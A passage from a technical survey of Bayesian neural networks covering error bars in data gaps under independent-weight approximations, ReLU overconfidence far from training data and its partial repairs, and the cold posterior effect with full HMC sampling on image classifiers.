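and suppose that exact measurements have fixed the function at zero at $x=-1$ and $x=1$. The output at $x=-1$ is always zero. At $x=1$ it is $2w_1+w_2$, so the measurement there requires $w_2=-2w_1$. At $x=0$ the output is $w_1$, about which the data say nothing. If $w_1$ has a standard deviation of 1 and $w_2$ always compensates, the error bar is 1 in the middle and 0 at both measurements.

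Independent weights cannot compensate for each other, so the variance at $x=1$ is $4\operatorname{Var}[w_1]+\operatorname{Var}[w_2]$. Keeping the error bar there down to 0.10 requires the standard deviation of $w_1$ to be at most 0.05, which also limits the error bar at $x=0$ to 0.05. Fitting the data this closely therefore makes the error bar in the gap too small.

MacKay encountered the same loss when he found that his error bars needed the full Hessian. Foong and colleagues credit him with this observation, which he did not explain in detail, and describe their theorem as the first proof that independent Gaussian weights can restrict predictive uncertainty so severely.

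Convex error bars are sometimes correct, as in the exact posterior for a straight line. Foong and colleagues therefore compared dropout and variational inference with independent weights against two references, HMC and the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network. The data formed two clusters in a two-dimensional input space, and the finite networks had 50 ReLUs. The two references gave almost identical results, with much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Dropout and variational inference gave no more uncertainty there than at the clusters.

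### Whether depth helps

A second hidden layer removes the obstacle in principle. In the example above, an additional unit can compute $\psi(\psi(x+1)-2\psi(x))$ with fixed weights. Its output is shaped like a tent, rising from 0 at both measurements to 1 at $x=0$. If a single random weight of standard deviation 1 connects this unit to the output, the error bar is 1 at $x=0$, in the gap, and 0 at the data, and no two weights are correlated.

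Foong and colleagues prove in their third theorem that, on any closed and bounded set of inputs, a ReLU network with two hidden layers can match any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function as closely as desired, with either independent Gaussian weights or dropout. The proof for Gaussian weights needs only two units in the second hidden layer. One outputs the desired mean, and the other outputs the desired standard deviation, which is then multiplied by a random weight with mean 0 and variance 1. The theorem fails if dropout also acts on the inputs.

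An approximation can match the posterior's mean and variance at each input without matching the posterior itself. In this construction, one random number sets the deviation from the mean everywhere, so a single measurement in the gap would appear to determine the function across the entire gap. This could mislead a user choosing several measurements.

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) went further in *Liberty or Depth* and argued that deep networks do not need correlated weights. They proved that two hidden layers with independent weights can approximate the whole predictive distribution at each input, not just its mean and variance, if the second layer is wide enough and the distribution is smooth enough. They also showed that in a linear network with three layers of independent weights, the products of weights that determine the output can all be correlated with one another.

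Farquhar and colleagues say that variational inference may not find these solutions. They may require an enormously wide network and very small variances for most of the weights. The variational objective penalizes shrinking each of these variances and does not reward uncertainty in a gap, where there are no data to fit.

#### What training finds

Foong and colleagues divided the error bar of the infinitely wide network by that of the approximation at 300 points along the line through their two clusters, so a perfect match would give a ratio of 1 everywhere. For both independent weights and dropout, the ratio was often around 10 in the gap and somewhat below 1 at the clusters, and adding layers did not help. When they started the optimisation from weights whose error bars already widened correctly in the gap, training removed the extra uncertainty. The problem therefore comes at least partly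 from the objective, and a better optimiser alone would not have fixed it.

They also tested the consequences on naval, which has 11,934 examples. Each model started with five random examples and added 50 more, either at random or where its predictive variance was highest. The table shows the error on test data afterwards, on a scale where always predicting the average gives about 1:

| Method | One layer, by variance | One layer, at random | Four layers, by variance | Four layers, at random |
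|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process (infinite width) | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Independent weights | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, the independent-weight network chose examples so badly that its predictions were little better than guessing the average. The naval inputs form clusters at different distances from the origin, and the network took no examples from the clusters nearest the origin. Dropout failed differently. It remained uncertain about clusters that it had already sampled heavily, which is roughly what one would expect from Osband's objection.

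Adding hidden layers appears to fix the choice of examples, but for networks with independent weights, part of the apparent improvement comes from worse results with random examples. The error with random examples rose from 0.15 to 0.32 as the network went from one hidden layer to four. The one-layer network with random examples still had a lower error than the four-layer network with either method of choosing examples.

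#### The evidence for depth

Farquhar and colleagues drew HMC samples from around one optimum in networks of about 1,000 parameters and fitted two Gaussians to them, one with correlations between weights and one without. Leaving out the correlations made the fit much worse in shallow networks but had almost no effect in deeper ones. On Iris, a small data set of flower measurements, variational inference did better with correlated weights than with uncorrelated ones when the network had one hidden layer, but not when it had more.

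For large image classifiers, they compared published results. They call a method without correlations between weights "marginally worse" in calibration on ImageNet than the same method with some correlations, which understates the difference. Leaving out the correlations roughly doubled the expected calibration error, from 0.020 to 0.046 for one network and from 0.028 to 0.057 for another. A third comparison favoured independent weights, 0.029 against 0.080, but it involved two different training methods.

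None of these comparisons measured error bars in a gap. A classifier can score well on ordinary test images regardless of what it predicts between clusters of data, and an approximation can be close to the posterior in weight space but miss the features that matter for predictions at a particular input. The direct tests found the failure in deep networks, for regression with few inputs and little data, though Farquhar and colleagues are right that nobody has proved it for such networks. It is not known whether anything similar affects image classifiers, partly because it is unclear what a gap between photographs would be.

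### Very wide networks

Treating the weights as independent can cause the opposite error in wider networks, whose average predictions may stay close to the prior mean of zero despite the data. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022) examines how far these predictions move from that mean, including in networks with a single hidden layer of 4,096,000 units.

A short argument for tanh units shows how a network can ignore its data. Let the output be $y(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_{j=1}^M z_j\tanh(u_jx+a_j)$, and give every $z_j$, $u_j$ and $a_j$ a standard Gaussian prior. Variational inference could always leave the weights at the prior, at no cost in divergence. It will therefore accept a divergence of at most some number $K$, the most that a better fit can gain. For targets $t_n$ and noise variance $1/\beta$,

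$$K\le\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_n(t_n^2+1)$$

which does not depend on the width $M$.

Shifting the mean of a weight away from zero costs half the square of the shift, and all the units share the budget $K$. A tanh unit affects the average prediction only if the mean of its outgoing weight and the mean of an incoming weight or bias both shift. With independent weights, each unit's contribution is then at most a product of two shifts, times $\sqrt{1+x^2}$ and divided by $\sqrt M$. Adding up the contributions gives

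$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[y(x)]\bigr|\le\frac{K\sqrt{1+x^2}}{\sqrt M}$$

As $M$ grows, the average prediction goes to zero even at the training inputs.

For two measurements with targets −1 and 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, $K$ is at most 200. At $x=1$ and a width of 4,096,000, the average prediction is therefore at most 0.14, even if the target there is 1. At a width of 50 the bound is 40, far above either target, so the argument does not explain failures in networks of ordinary size. It also does not apply to ReLUs, because their average output under the prior is positive and tiny shifts in all the outgoing weights can add up to a useful prediction.

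Neal concluded that a Bayesian network need not be small. This holds for the exact posterior, which approaches that of a Gaussian process as the network gets wider and still fits the data. But when the posterior is approximated by treating the weights as independent, a wide enough tanh network no longer fits the data.

### Richer approximations

The theorems do not cover approximations with correlated weights, but a full covariance matrix is as large as the Hessian and becomes impractical at similar network sizes. Foong and colleagues ran full-covariance variational inference only on networks with one hidden layer because it was slow, and they attribute its poor scores on the random splits to optimisation difficulties.

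Methods that need less computation keep only some of the correlations between weights. In the sparse middle region of Yao and colleagues' second problem, one such method did better than treating the weights as independent, but far worse than HMC. Yao and colleagues found no reliable advantage across all their experiments, probably because the true posteriors lacked the patterns of dependence these methods assume. A single Gaussian also covers only one optimum, however many correlations it includes. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), which compares network architectures and inference algorithms, still describes estimating a posterior with many separate peaks as the core challenge.

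## Confidence far from all data in ReLU networks, 2019 to 2026

Even independent Gaussian weights give error bars that grow without limit far from all the data, though not in a gap between clusters. Growing error bars don't guarantee that a classifier becomes less confident, because the activation also grows with distance, and a larger activation makes the prediction more confident. Whether confidence falls depends on whether the error bars or the activation grows faster.

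### Why a ReLU network ends in a straight line

A ReLU, $\psi(z)=\max(0,z)$, is either off (zero) or on (equal to its weighted sum). Take a two-class network with one input and the activation

$$a(x)=\psi(x+1)-2\,\psi(x-1)$$

Between $-1$ and 1 only the first unit is on, and $a=x+1$. Above 1 both units are on and no further unit switches, so $a=3-x$ for all $x>1$. If all the training inputs lie between $-1$ and 1, the network gives class 1 the higher probability throughout the training region. At $x=10$ it gives class 2 a probability of 0.999, although there were no training inputs there.

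Larger networks behave the same way. As the input moves outwards from the origin along a ray, it equals $\delta x$ for a fixed $x$ and a growing $\delta$. The weighted sum entering each first-layer unit is then a straight line in $\delta$, so it changes sign at most once. After the last of these changes, the first layer's outputs are also straight lines, and so are the sums entering the second layer, each of which can change sign at most once more. The same argument applies to every later layer. Because the network has finitely many units, there is a distance beyond which none of these sums changes sign and every output is a straight line in $\delta$.

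Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this differently. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear, up to a constant, within each. A ray cannot return to a convex region it has left, so it eventually stays in one. Their proof also covers convolutional and residual networks.

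### Confidence that tends to one

In the last region, the output for class $k$ is $\delta\,v_k^{\mathsf T}x+c_k$, where $v_k$ and $c_k$ no longer change. Let $k$ be the class with the steepest upward slope $v_k^{\mathsf T}x$. The softmax gives it the probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\ne k}\exp\left(-\delta\,(v_k-v_l)^{\mathsf T}x+c_l-c_k\right)}$$

Every exponent goes to minus infinity as $\delta$ grows, so the probability tends to 1. A tie for the steepest slope would prevent this. Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have the same $v$ within any region. Ties then occur only for a negligible set of directions, so the result holds for almost every $x$. The two-unit network above violates the assumption to the left of $-1$, where both units are off and the forecast stays at 0.5. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine two classes having the same $v$ in a normally trained network.

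Temperature scaling does not stop confidence from approaching 1 far from the data. Dividing the logits by 2 halves their slopes, so an input must be about twice as far away to get the same confidence. Rejecting low-confidence predictions does not help either, because these distant inputs get the highest confidence.

Hein and colleagues tested how far away the problem begins by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9 percent confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. The scaled noise is no longer an image, since pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and the theorem strictly applies only to unbounded inputs. But when they clipped the values back to the valid range, the networks were still more than 95 percent confident on at least 98.7 percent of the images.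 At a factor of 28, clipping sets about 96 percent of the pixel values to the maximum, so the house-number network was overconfident about nearly blank images.

Hein and colleagues also trained networks to be uncertain about noise images and about the most confidently classified image they could find near each one. The median factor rose to $3\times10^{15}$ for the digits and to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. Training can push the overconfident region further out but can't remove it, because the theorem holds for nearly any weights.

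Networks built from Gaussian bumps avoid this problem because all their outputs go to zero far from the training data, which gives each of $K$ classes a probability near $1/K$. The same decay to zero made the relevance vector machine overconfident in regression, where an output of zero is a definite prediction, but in two-class classification an activation of zero gives each class a probability of $1/2$. However, a Bayesian classifier made of bumps would have no epistemic uncertainty far from the data, since all its weight settings give the same probabilities there. A detector that used only epistemic uncertainty would miss inputs there.

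### A Gaussian over the last layer

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, asked what changes when a two-class network has a Gaussian distribution over its weights. The simplest case keeps all the layers fixed except the last. Far along a ray, the outputs of the last hidden layer are approximately $\delta h$ for some fixed vector $h$. If the last layer's weights have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the activation has

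$$\text{mean}\approx\delta\,\mu^{\mathsf T}h,\qquad \text{variance}\approx\delta^2\,h^{\mathsf T}\Sigma h$$

so its standard deviation grows at the same rate as its mean. MacKay's moderated output divides the mean by $\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}$, where $s^2$ is the variance, before applying the logistic function $f$. The factor $\delta$ cancels, and the confidence tends to

$$f\!\left(\frac{|\mu^{\mathsf T}h|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,h^{\mathsf T}\Sigma h}}\right)$$

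which is below 1 whenever $h^{\mathsf T}\Sigma h$ is positive. A Gaussian over all the layers gives a similar result if one uses MacKay's linear approximation, because the gradient of the output also grows in proportion to $\delta$. The theorems do not require the Gaussian to be a good approximation to the posterior, or even to come from Bayes' theorem.

Suppose the activation has mean $2\delta$ and variance $\delta^2$. A single network with activation $2\delta$ has a confidence of 0.88 at $\delta=1$, and this tends to 1. With the Gaussian, the moderated activation is

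$$\frac{2\delta}{\sqrt{1+\pi\delta^2/8}}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi/8}}\approx3.19$$

and the confidence tends to 0.96.

The Gaussian lowers the confidence at every distance, but the confidence still rises as the input moves away from the data, from 0.84 at $\delta=1$ towards 0.96. The prediction therefore becomes more certain, with its entropy falling from 0.43 to 0.17, even though the error bar on the activation grows without limit. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that this is typical. If the network has no bias terms, the confidence approaches its limit from below once the ray has entered its last linear region.

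Averaging exactly, instead of using MacKay's approximation, shows why. Far enough from the data, every weight setting gives class 1 a probability close to 1 if its line slopes up, or close to 0 if it slopes down. The averaged probability of class 1 therefore approaches the posterior probability that the slope is positive. In the example, the slope has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so this probability is 0.977, slightly more than the moderated output. The argument works for any distribution over the weights that gives zero probability to a slope of exactly zero.

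### Why the repair is partial

More training data can push the limit very close to 1. Four times as much would roughly halve the standard deviation of a slope that the data determine, raising the limit in the example from 0.96 to 0.998. The new data all lie inside the training region, yet they make the network more confident at every distance beyond it. The added confidence is correct if the activation continues in a straight line, but data from the training region cannot establish that it does.

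The theorems give a weaker guarantee than the exact limit. In the last-layer case, the upper bound on the confidence is $f\bigl(\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}\bigr)$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. If the mean weights have length 5 and the best-determined direction has a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound differs from 1 by about $2\times10^{-35}$, so "fixes" in the paper's title is too strong a word for what the theorems guarantee.

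A wider prior lowers the limit, but Kristiadi and colleagues also prove that it lowers confidence everywhere, including on familiar inputs. They chose the prior's width to favor good forecasts on validation images and high entropy on noise. The table shows average confidence, in percent, for networks trained on the two classes of each data set that were hardest to tell apart. The pixel values of the noise images were multiplied by 100.

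| Data set | Familiar images, single network | Familiar images, last-layer Gaussian | Noise, single network | Noise, last-layer Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9 | 79.4 | 100.0 | 67.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 76.4 | 98.9 | 50.6 |
| House numbers | 99.4 | 80.7 | 98.8 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 53.5 |

The result on noise is impressive, with confidence close to the ideal 50 percent on three of the four data sets. On MNIST, the AUROC for telling noise from digits rose from 0.002 to 0.996. The first figure is so low because the single network was more confident about the noise than about the digits. But confidence on familiar images also fell, by about 20 percentage points or more. Accuracy stayed the same because moderation leaves the predicted class unchanged. A similar network in the experiments by Hein and colleagues misclassified only 0.5 percent of digits, so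 a confidence of 79.4 percent on MNIST is almost certainly much too low, which means calibration near the data got worse.

The proofs cover only two classes, and the experiments with more classes were mixed. Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied noise by 2,000 and compared the last-layer Gaussian with Laplace approximations over all layers, one with independent weights and one that kept some of the correlations within each layer (a "Kronecker-factored" approximation). The table again gives the average confidence in percent:

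| Trained on | Ideal | Single network | Last layer | All layers, independent | All layers, Kronecker-factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 84.9 | 55.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 98.7 | 17.4 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| House numbers | 10 | 98.7 | 27.5 | 60.8 | 62.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 99.5 | 5.9 | 41.5 | 37.1 |

The last-layer method performed badly on MNIST, where it was 99.9 percent confident about noise and had an AUROC of 0.096, although they write that all the Bayesian methods performed well far from the data. On the other three data sets, the last-layer method came closest to the ideal. Independent weights did about as well as the Kronecker-factored approximation except on MNIST, which fits the idea that correlations between weights matter more in a gap between data points than far from all the data.

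The last-layer method is also fast, taking 1.7 seconds to predict the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.2 seconds for the single network and 151 seconds for the Kronecker-factored approximation. This speed helps explain why researchers later turned to last-layer methods for much larger models.

### Adding infinitely many features

Confidence stays away from one half because the variance of the activation grows only as fast as the square of its mean. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) remove this limit in a second paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. They add to the network's output a random function built from ReLUs that switch on one after another as the input moves outwards.

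With one input, place $K$ ReLUs at evenly spaced points $c_i$ between 0 and $C$, and give each an independent random weight with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2C/K$. At an input $x$ between 0 and $C$, only the units with $c_i<x$ are on. As $K$ grows, the variance of their weighted sum becomes an integral:

$$\frac{\sigma^2C}{K}\sum_{c_i<x}(x-c_i)^2\;\longrightarrow\;\sigma^2\int_0^x(x-c)^2\,dc=\frac{\sigma^2x^3}{3}$$

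The result does not depend on $C$, so the features can continue to infinity. There is then no last switch for an input to pass, and the variance keeps growing with the cube of the distance. With finitely many features, the variance would go back to growing with the square of the distance once the input passed the last switch. Mirror-image features cover negative inputs, and for several input variables Kristiadi and colleagues average the variance over the variables. The added function is a Gaussian process with mean zero, so it does not change the mean activation.

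The moderated activation now has a numerator proportional to $\delta$ and a denominator proportional to $\delta^{3/2}$, so it shrinks like $1/\sqrt\delta$ and the confidence tends to one half. For $K$ classes, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the confidence tends to $1/K$, assuming MacKay's linear approximation and a multi-class version of moderation. The added function eventually outgrows the straight line and is as likely to end up positive as negative. Unlike in a network made of bumps, the even split between classes is then entirely epistemic, because each sampled function predicts a single class with certainty.

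The repair can take a long time to show. The table continues the earlier example and adds a variance of $0.01\delta^3$, small enough to leave the forecast at $\delta=1$ almost unchanged:

| Distance $\delta$ | Single network | Gaussian weights | Gaussian weights and extra features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
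| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

How soon the confidence falls depends on $\sigma^2$, which the training data barely constrain because the added function is constructed to be close to zero near them. The extended model in effect combines a posterior for the network with a prior for everything the network does not capture. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela's repair of the relevance vector machine is similar in this respect.

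In tests on images from MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with scaled-up pixel values, the extended model's confidence fell to that of a uniform prediction at a fairly small scaling factor. With the last-layer Gaussian alone, confidence never quite fell to that level, and on MNIST it stayed far above the ideal 10 percent. Unfamiliar images of ordinary brightness are much closer to the training data, and the basic extension barely affects them. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore added features to the outputs of the hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may lie farther from the familiar ones.

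They measured the detector's false positive rate at a threshold with a true positive rate of 95 percent. When the feature variances were tuned only on familiar images, this rate fell from 24.8 to 3.9 percent on MNIST but only from 29.8 to 29.6 percent on CIFAR-10. Tuning on noise images as well lowered the CIFAR-10 rate to 24.2 percent but slightly raised the calibration error. They expected this trade-off because a single variance per layer cannot be both large for unfamiliar images and small for nearby training images.

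### Six classifiers on a known rule

Predicting a probability of one half far from the data is cautious, but it is calibrated only if both classes are equally common there. Checking this requires a problem where the rule that generates the data is known, like MacKay's robot arm. Grefsrud, Blaser and Buanes (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, built two such problems. Each input is a point in the plane whose angle is random and unrelated to its class. Its distance from the origin follows a gamma distribution that differs between the two classes, so the true probability of each class is known at every point.

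They trained on between 250 and 10,000 points, nearly all of them within a distance of about 30 in the first problem and 20 in the second. The unfamiliar test points lay at distances of 80 to 120 and of 700 to 1,000. Four of the six classifiers were fully connected networks, in the main experiment with three hidden layers of 200 ReLUs:

- an ensemble of 20 networks
- an ensemble whose training pushes half of the members towards each class
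- dropout at test time, with 200 passes
- evidential deep learning, in which one network outputs the parameters of a distribution over class probabilities

The other two were a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential covariance and a Dirichlet process mixture, which models the inputs and labels jointly as a mixture of an unlimited number of simple distributions.

All six methods were reasonably well calibrated where training data were plentiful. On the distant points, the networks gave class 1 a probability of about 1, with an uncertainty close to zero. The main exception was evidential learning, which gave noisy probabilities of around 0.9 on the first problem. The Gaussian process stayed near 0.5 for every size of training set. The Dirichlet process mixture was near 0.5 with little data but drifted towards 1 as the training set grew. Grefsrud and colleagues suspect a numerical fault,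 since the mixture's prior should give 0.5.

They also varied the network size and training settings. Some settings produced less extreme predictions, but those networks had also learned the training data poorly. Replacing the ReLUs with tanh units, whose outputs level off, lowered the predicted probabilities far from the data to around 0.8 and sometimes increased the uncertainty.

These results do not conflict with the theorem on Gaussian weights. None of the four networks had a Gaussian distribution over its weights, and Grefsrud and colleagues left Laplace approximations, variational inference and Markov chain Monte Carlo to future work. The ensembles and dropout can be seen as rough approximations to a posterior, but they average over a finite set of networks. If every network in the set slopes the same way, the averaged confidence tends to 1 and the disagreement to 0. Class 1 was already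 the more common class at the edge of the training data, so the networks probably all sloped upwards.

Exact posterior samples could have given much the same result. In the example with a limit of 0.977, twenty such samples would all favour the same class about 63 percent of the time, and their average would then show complete certainty. Averaging analytically over a Gaussian avoids this sampling problem, but with 10,000 training points its limit might also have been very close to 1.

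Not all of the extreme forecasts were wrong. In the second problem, the two gamma distributions have the same shape but different scales, 2 and 4, so the true odds at a distance of 100 are about nine billion to one. The networks had no evidence about distant points, but they happened to extrapolate correctly, and their forecasts almost matched the true probabilities in the tail of that problem's test set. The Gaussian process and the mixture were more cautious but badly calibrated there, and they gave class 1 too low a probability in the tails of both problems. On the first problem, the networks' forecasts were already inaccurate in the tail.

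Grefsrud and colleagues then gave both classes the same distribution, so that either label was equally likely at every point. Far from the data, the predictions of both ensembles and of dropout now varied greatly with the direction and the training settings. With suitable settings, evidential learning correctly gave 0.5, but its uncertainty was near zero. The Gaussian process also gave 0.5 with almost no uncertainty, because its fitted prior variance shrank towards zero as data were added. This amounts to assuming that there is no pattern anywhere because there is none in the training region. Only the Dirichlet process mixture gave 0.5 with high uncertainty, but Grefsrud and colleagues could run it on this problem with at most 2,000 training points.

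## Accurate posterior sampling in modern networks, 2020 to 2026

A Bayesian network's bad forecast may come from the approximation or from the Bayesian model itself. Researchers could tell which in the gap tests of 2019 because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is practical for a network with 50 hidden units. For image classifiers, nobody had posterior samples accurate enough for this comparison until two groups, both with members at Google, produced them in 2020 and 2021. The groups at first came to opposite conclusions about the model.

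### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, studied a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 photographs and a text network that judges whether film reviews from the IMDB website are positive. Besides the posterior itself, they sampled from sharpened versions of it:

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\bigl(p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\bigr)^{1/T}$$

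At a temperature $T=1$ this is the ordinary posterior. A "cold" posterior, with $T<1$, counts every training example $1/T$ times and narrows the prior to match, and at $T=0$ only the most probable weights remain. (Temperature scaling is something else: it rescales a network's outputs after training.)

Their sampler estimates the gradient of the energy $E(w)=-\log p(w\mid D)$ from a small batch of examples. With step size $h$, friction $\gamma$ and a vector $r$ of standard Gaussian noise, each step is

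$$p\leftarrow(1-h\gamma)\,p-h\,\nabla\tilde E(w)+\sqrt{2\gamma hT}\;r,\qquad w\leftarrow w+h\,p$$

where $p$ is the momentum. Like the variant of HMC that Neal tried without an acceptance step, the sampler never rejects a step, so it is exact only for very small steps.

On CIFAR-10, the averaged forecast at temperature $T=1$ was worse than the forecast of a single ordinary network, which reached 92.2 percent accuracy. Temperatures below 0.1 greatly improved both accuracy and log-likelihood, and even at $T=10^{-4}$ the averaged forecast beat the single network. Cold posteriors also improved the Brier score and the expected calibration error. On the film reviews, the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2.

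Lowering the temperature is a problem for anyone who wants uncertainty outside the training data, because it multiplies the covariance of a Gaussian posterior by $T$. In the two-weight model with a hundred measurements at $x=1$, the error bar at $x=-1$ is 1.41 at $T=1$, 0.45 at $T=0.1$ and 0.014 at $T=10^{-4}$. The posteriors that gave the best forecasts on test images had lost most of their epistemic uncertainty both at the training data and away from it.

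Researchers had been using cold posteriors for years. Wenzel and colleagues list several earlier papers that sampled at $T<1$, two of them by accident. Papers on variational inference had done something similar by giving the divergence from the prior a weight below 1, in one case as low as $10^{-5}$. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at $T=1$.

They first suspected their sampler, so they drew small networks from the prior, generated data from them, and ran both their sampler and HMC on that data. Here theory guarantees that $T=1$ is best on average, and it was best with both samplers. Changing the batch size in the main experiments didn't remove the effect, and their analysis of the number of samples suggested that averaging over more of them wouldn't either. But the small networks had at most three layers of ten units, so agreement with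 HMC on them is limited evidence that the sampler is accurate on a 20-layer network.

### Rival explanations

Wenzel and colleagues then examined the prior, a standard Gaussian on every weight. A network drawn from it put nearly all CIFAR-10 photographs into the same few classes, which is an implausible assumption about the data. The best temperature stayed well below 1 for every prior variance they tried, and the advantage of temperatures below 1 grew in deeper and wider networks. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), a review, cites later work in which heavier-tailed priors reduced this advantage.

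Aitchison, in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020), attributed the cold posterior effect to a misspecified likelihood. Builders of benchmark data sets tend to keep only images with a clear label. If $S$ annotators label each image independently, each choosing label $y$ with probability $p(y\mid x,w)$, and the builders keep an image only when all of them agree, then the probability that all $S$ choose $y$ is $p(y\mid x,w)^S$, so each image should count $S$ times. With ten annotators, a posterior that counts each image once is too wide. Cooling it to $T=0.1$ corrects this, although it also changes the prior.

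If the theory is right, adding random errors to the labels should remove the effect, because it destroys the consensus. In Aitchison's experiments, the effect disappeared as label noise increased, and eventually reversed. Label noise also changes how well any network can fit the data, so other explanations could predict the same result. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that, by Aitchison's own account, curation explains only part of the effect.

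Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, pointed to data augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues had trained on randomly flipped and shifted copies of the photographs, as most people do. Izmailov and colleagues reran their code on CIFAR-10 with and without this step, and with two kinds of normalisation. (Batch normalisation makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch, which muddles the likelihood, while filter response normalisation does not.)

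| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, $T=1$ | Accuracy, $T=0.1$ | Negative log-likelihood, $T=1$ | Negative log-likelihood, $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling the posterior helped in both cases with data augmentation and hurt in both cases without it. A plausible reason is that augmentation supplies more information than the likelihood counts. If the program picks one of ten versions of a photograph at random each time, each version counts on average as a tenth of an example. If the ten versions were independent examples, the correct posterior would count the photograph ten times. They are not independent, so the correct count is between one and ten.

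The table shows that the Bayesian posterior does not always predict badly, but this does not help a practitioner much, because the best forecasts in the table still come from augmentation with a cold posterior. Izmailov and colleagues also disagree with Wenzel and colleagues about an earlier experiment that Wenzel's group ran without augmentation or batch normalisation. Wenzel and colleagues call the result slightly inconclusive but conclude that the cold posterior effect remained. Izmailov and colleagues conclude from the same plot that performance at $T=1$ was close to the best.

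Data augmentation cannot explain the cold posterior effect on the film reviews, because that network was trained without it. The sampler or its settings may be responsible. Wenzel and colleagues had reported 81 percent accuracy at $T=1$, but Izmailov and colleagues got 85.5 percent when they ran the published code with its default settings. When they used HMC, $T=1$ gave better accuracy and log-likelihood on the reviews than any other temperature they tried, though colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated.

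Kapoor and colleagues (2022), whose work the *Primer* summarises, modelled aleatoric uncertainty in the likelihood more carefully. A standard softmax likelihood does not account for the fact that CIFAR-10 labels are almost free of noise. Correcting this reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

A 2024 chapter of *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* offers a more general account, in which a wrong prior or likelihood produces a cold posterior effect only if the resulting posterior underfits, meaning it fits the data less closely than it should. Data augmentation, data curation and an unsuitable prior could all cause underfitting. The chapter also shows that a cold posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different combination of prior and likelihood, so choosing the temperature $T$ amounts to choosing a model.

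For a classifier this takes one line. A sharpened likelihood no longer sums to one over the classes, so it has to be divided by a factor $Z$ and multiplied by it again:

$$p(y\mid x,w)^{1/T}=\frac{p(y\mid x,w)^{1/T}}{Z(x,w)}\cdot Z(x,w),\qquad Z(x,w)=\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x,w)^{1/T}$$

The fraction is a proper likelihood. The remaining factors $Z$, one for each training image, don't depend on the labels and can be absorbed into the prior. With two classes and $T=0.1$, $Z$ is 0.90 for weights that give one class a probability of 0.99 and 0.002 for weights that give each class 0.5, so the implied prior strongly favours weights that are confident on the training images. The prior therefore has to change along with the likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues had already rejected Wilson and Izmailov's claim that changing the likelihood alone was enough.

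In Aitchison's example, $Z$ is the probability that all ten annotators agree, so the implied prior expresses the belief that curating the images justifies. That belief concerns the training images and gives no reason to be confident about images that nobody selected for clarity, but a cold posterior narrows the error bars on those images too.

None of these explanations accounts for the whole effect. According to the *Primer*, it persists in some models after allowing for augmentation, and the question was still open in 2023.

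### Sixty million passes through the training data

Izmailov and colleagues ran full HMC on modern networks to find out how the true posterior behaves. They used the acceptance step and computed gradients from all the training data. Their main network was again a 20-layer residual network, trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images without augmentation. They replaced its ReLUs with a smooth activation function, which made proposals easier to accept.

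"What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?" (2021) ran three chains of 290 rounds each and discarded the first 50 rounds of each chain, which left 720 weight settings. Each round produced one new weight setting and required 70,248 leapfrog steps, which took about an hour on 512 TPUs (Google's chips for machine learning). The three chains made about 61 million passes through the training images, compared with 500 for an ordinary network. The paper used the samples as a reference and did not propose the method for practical use.

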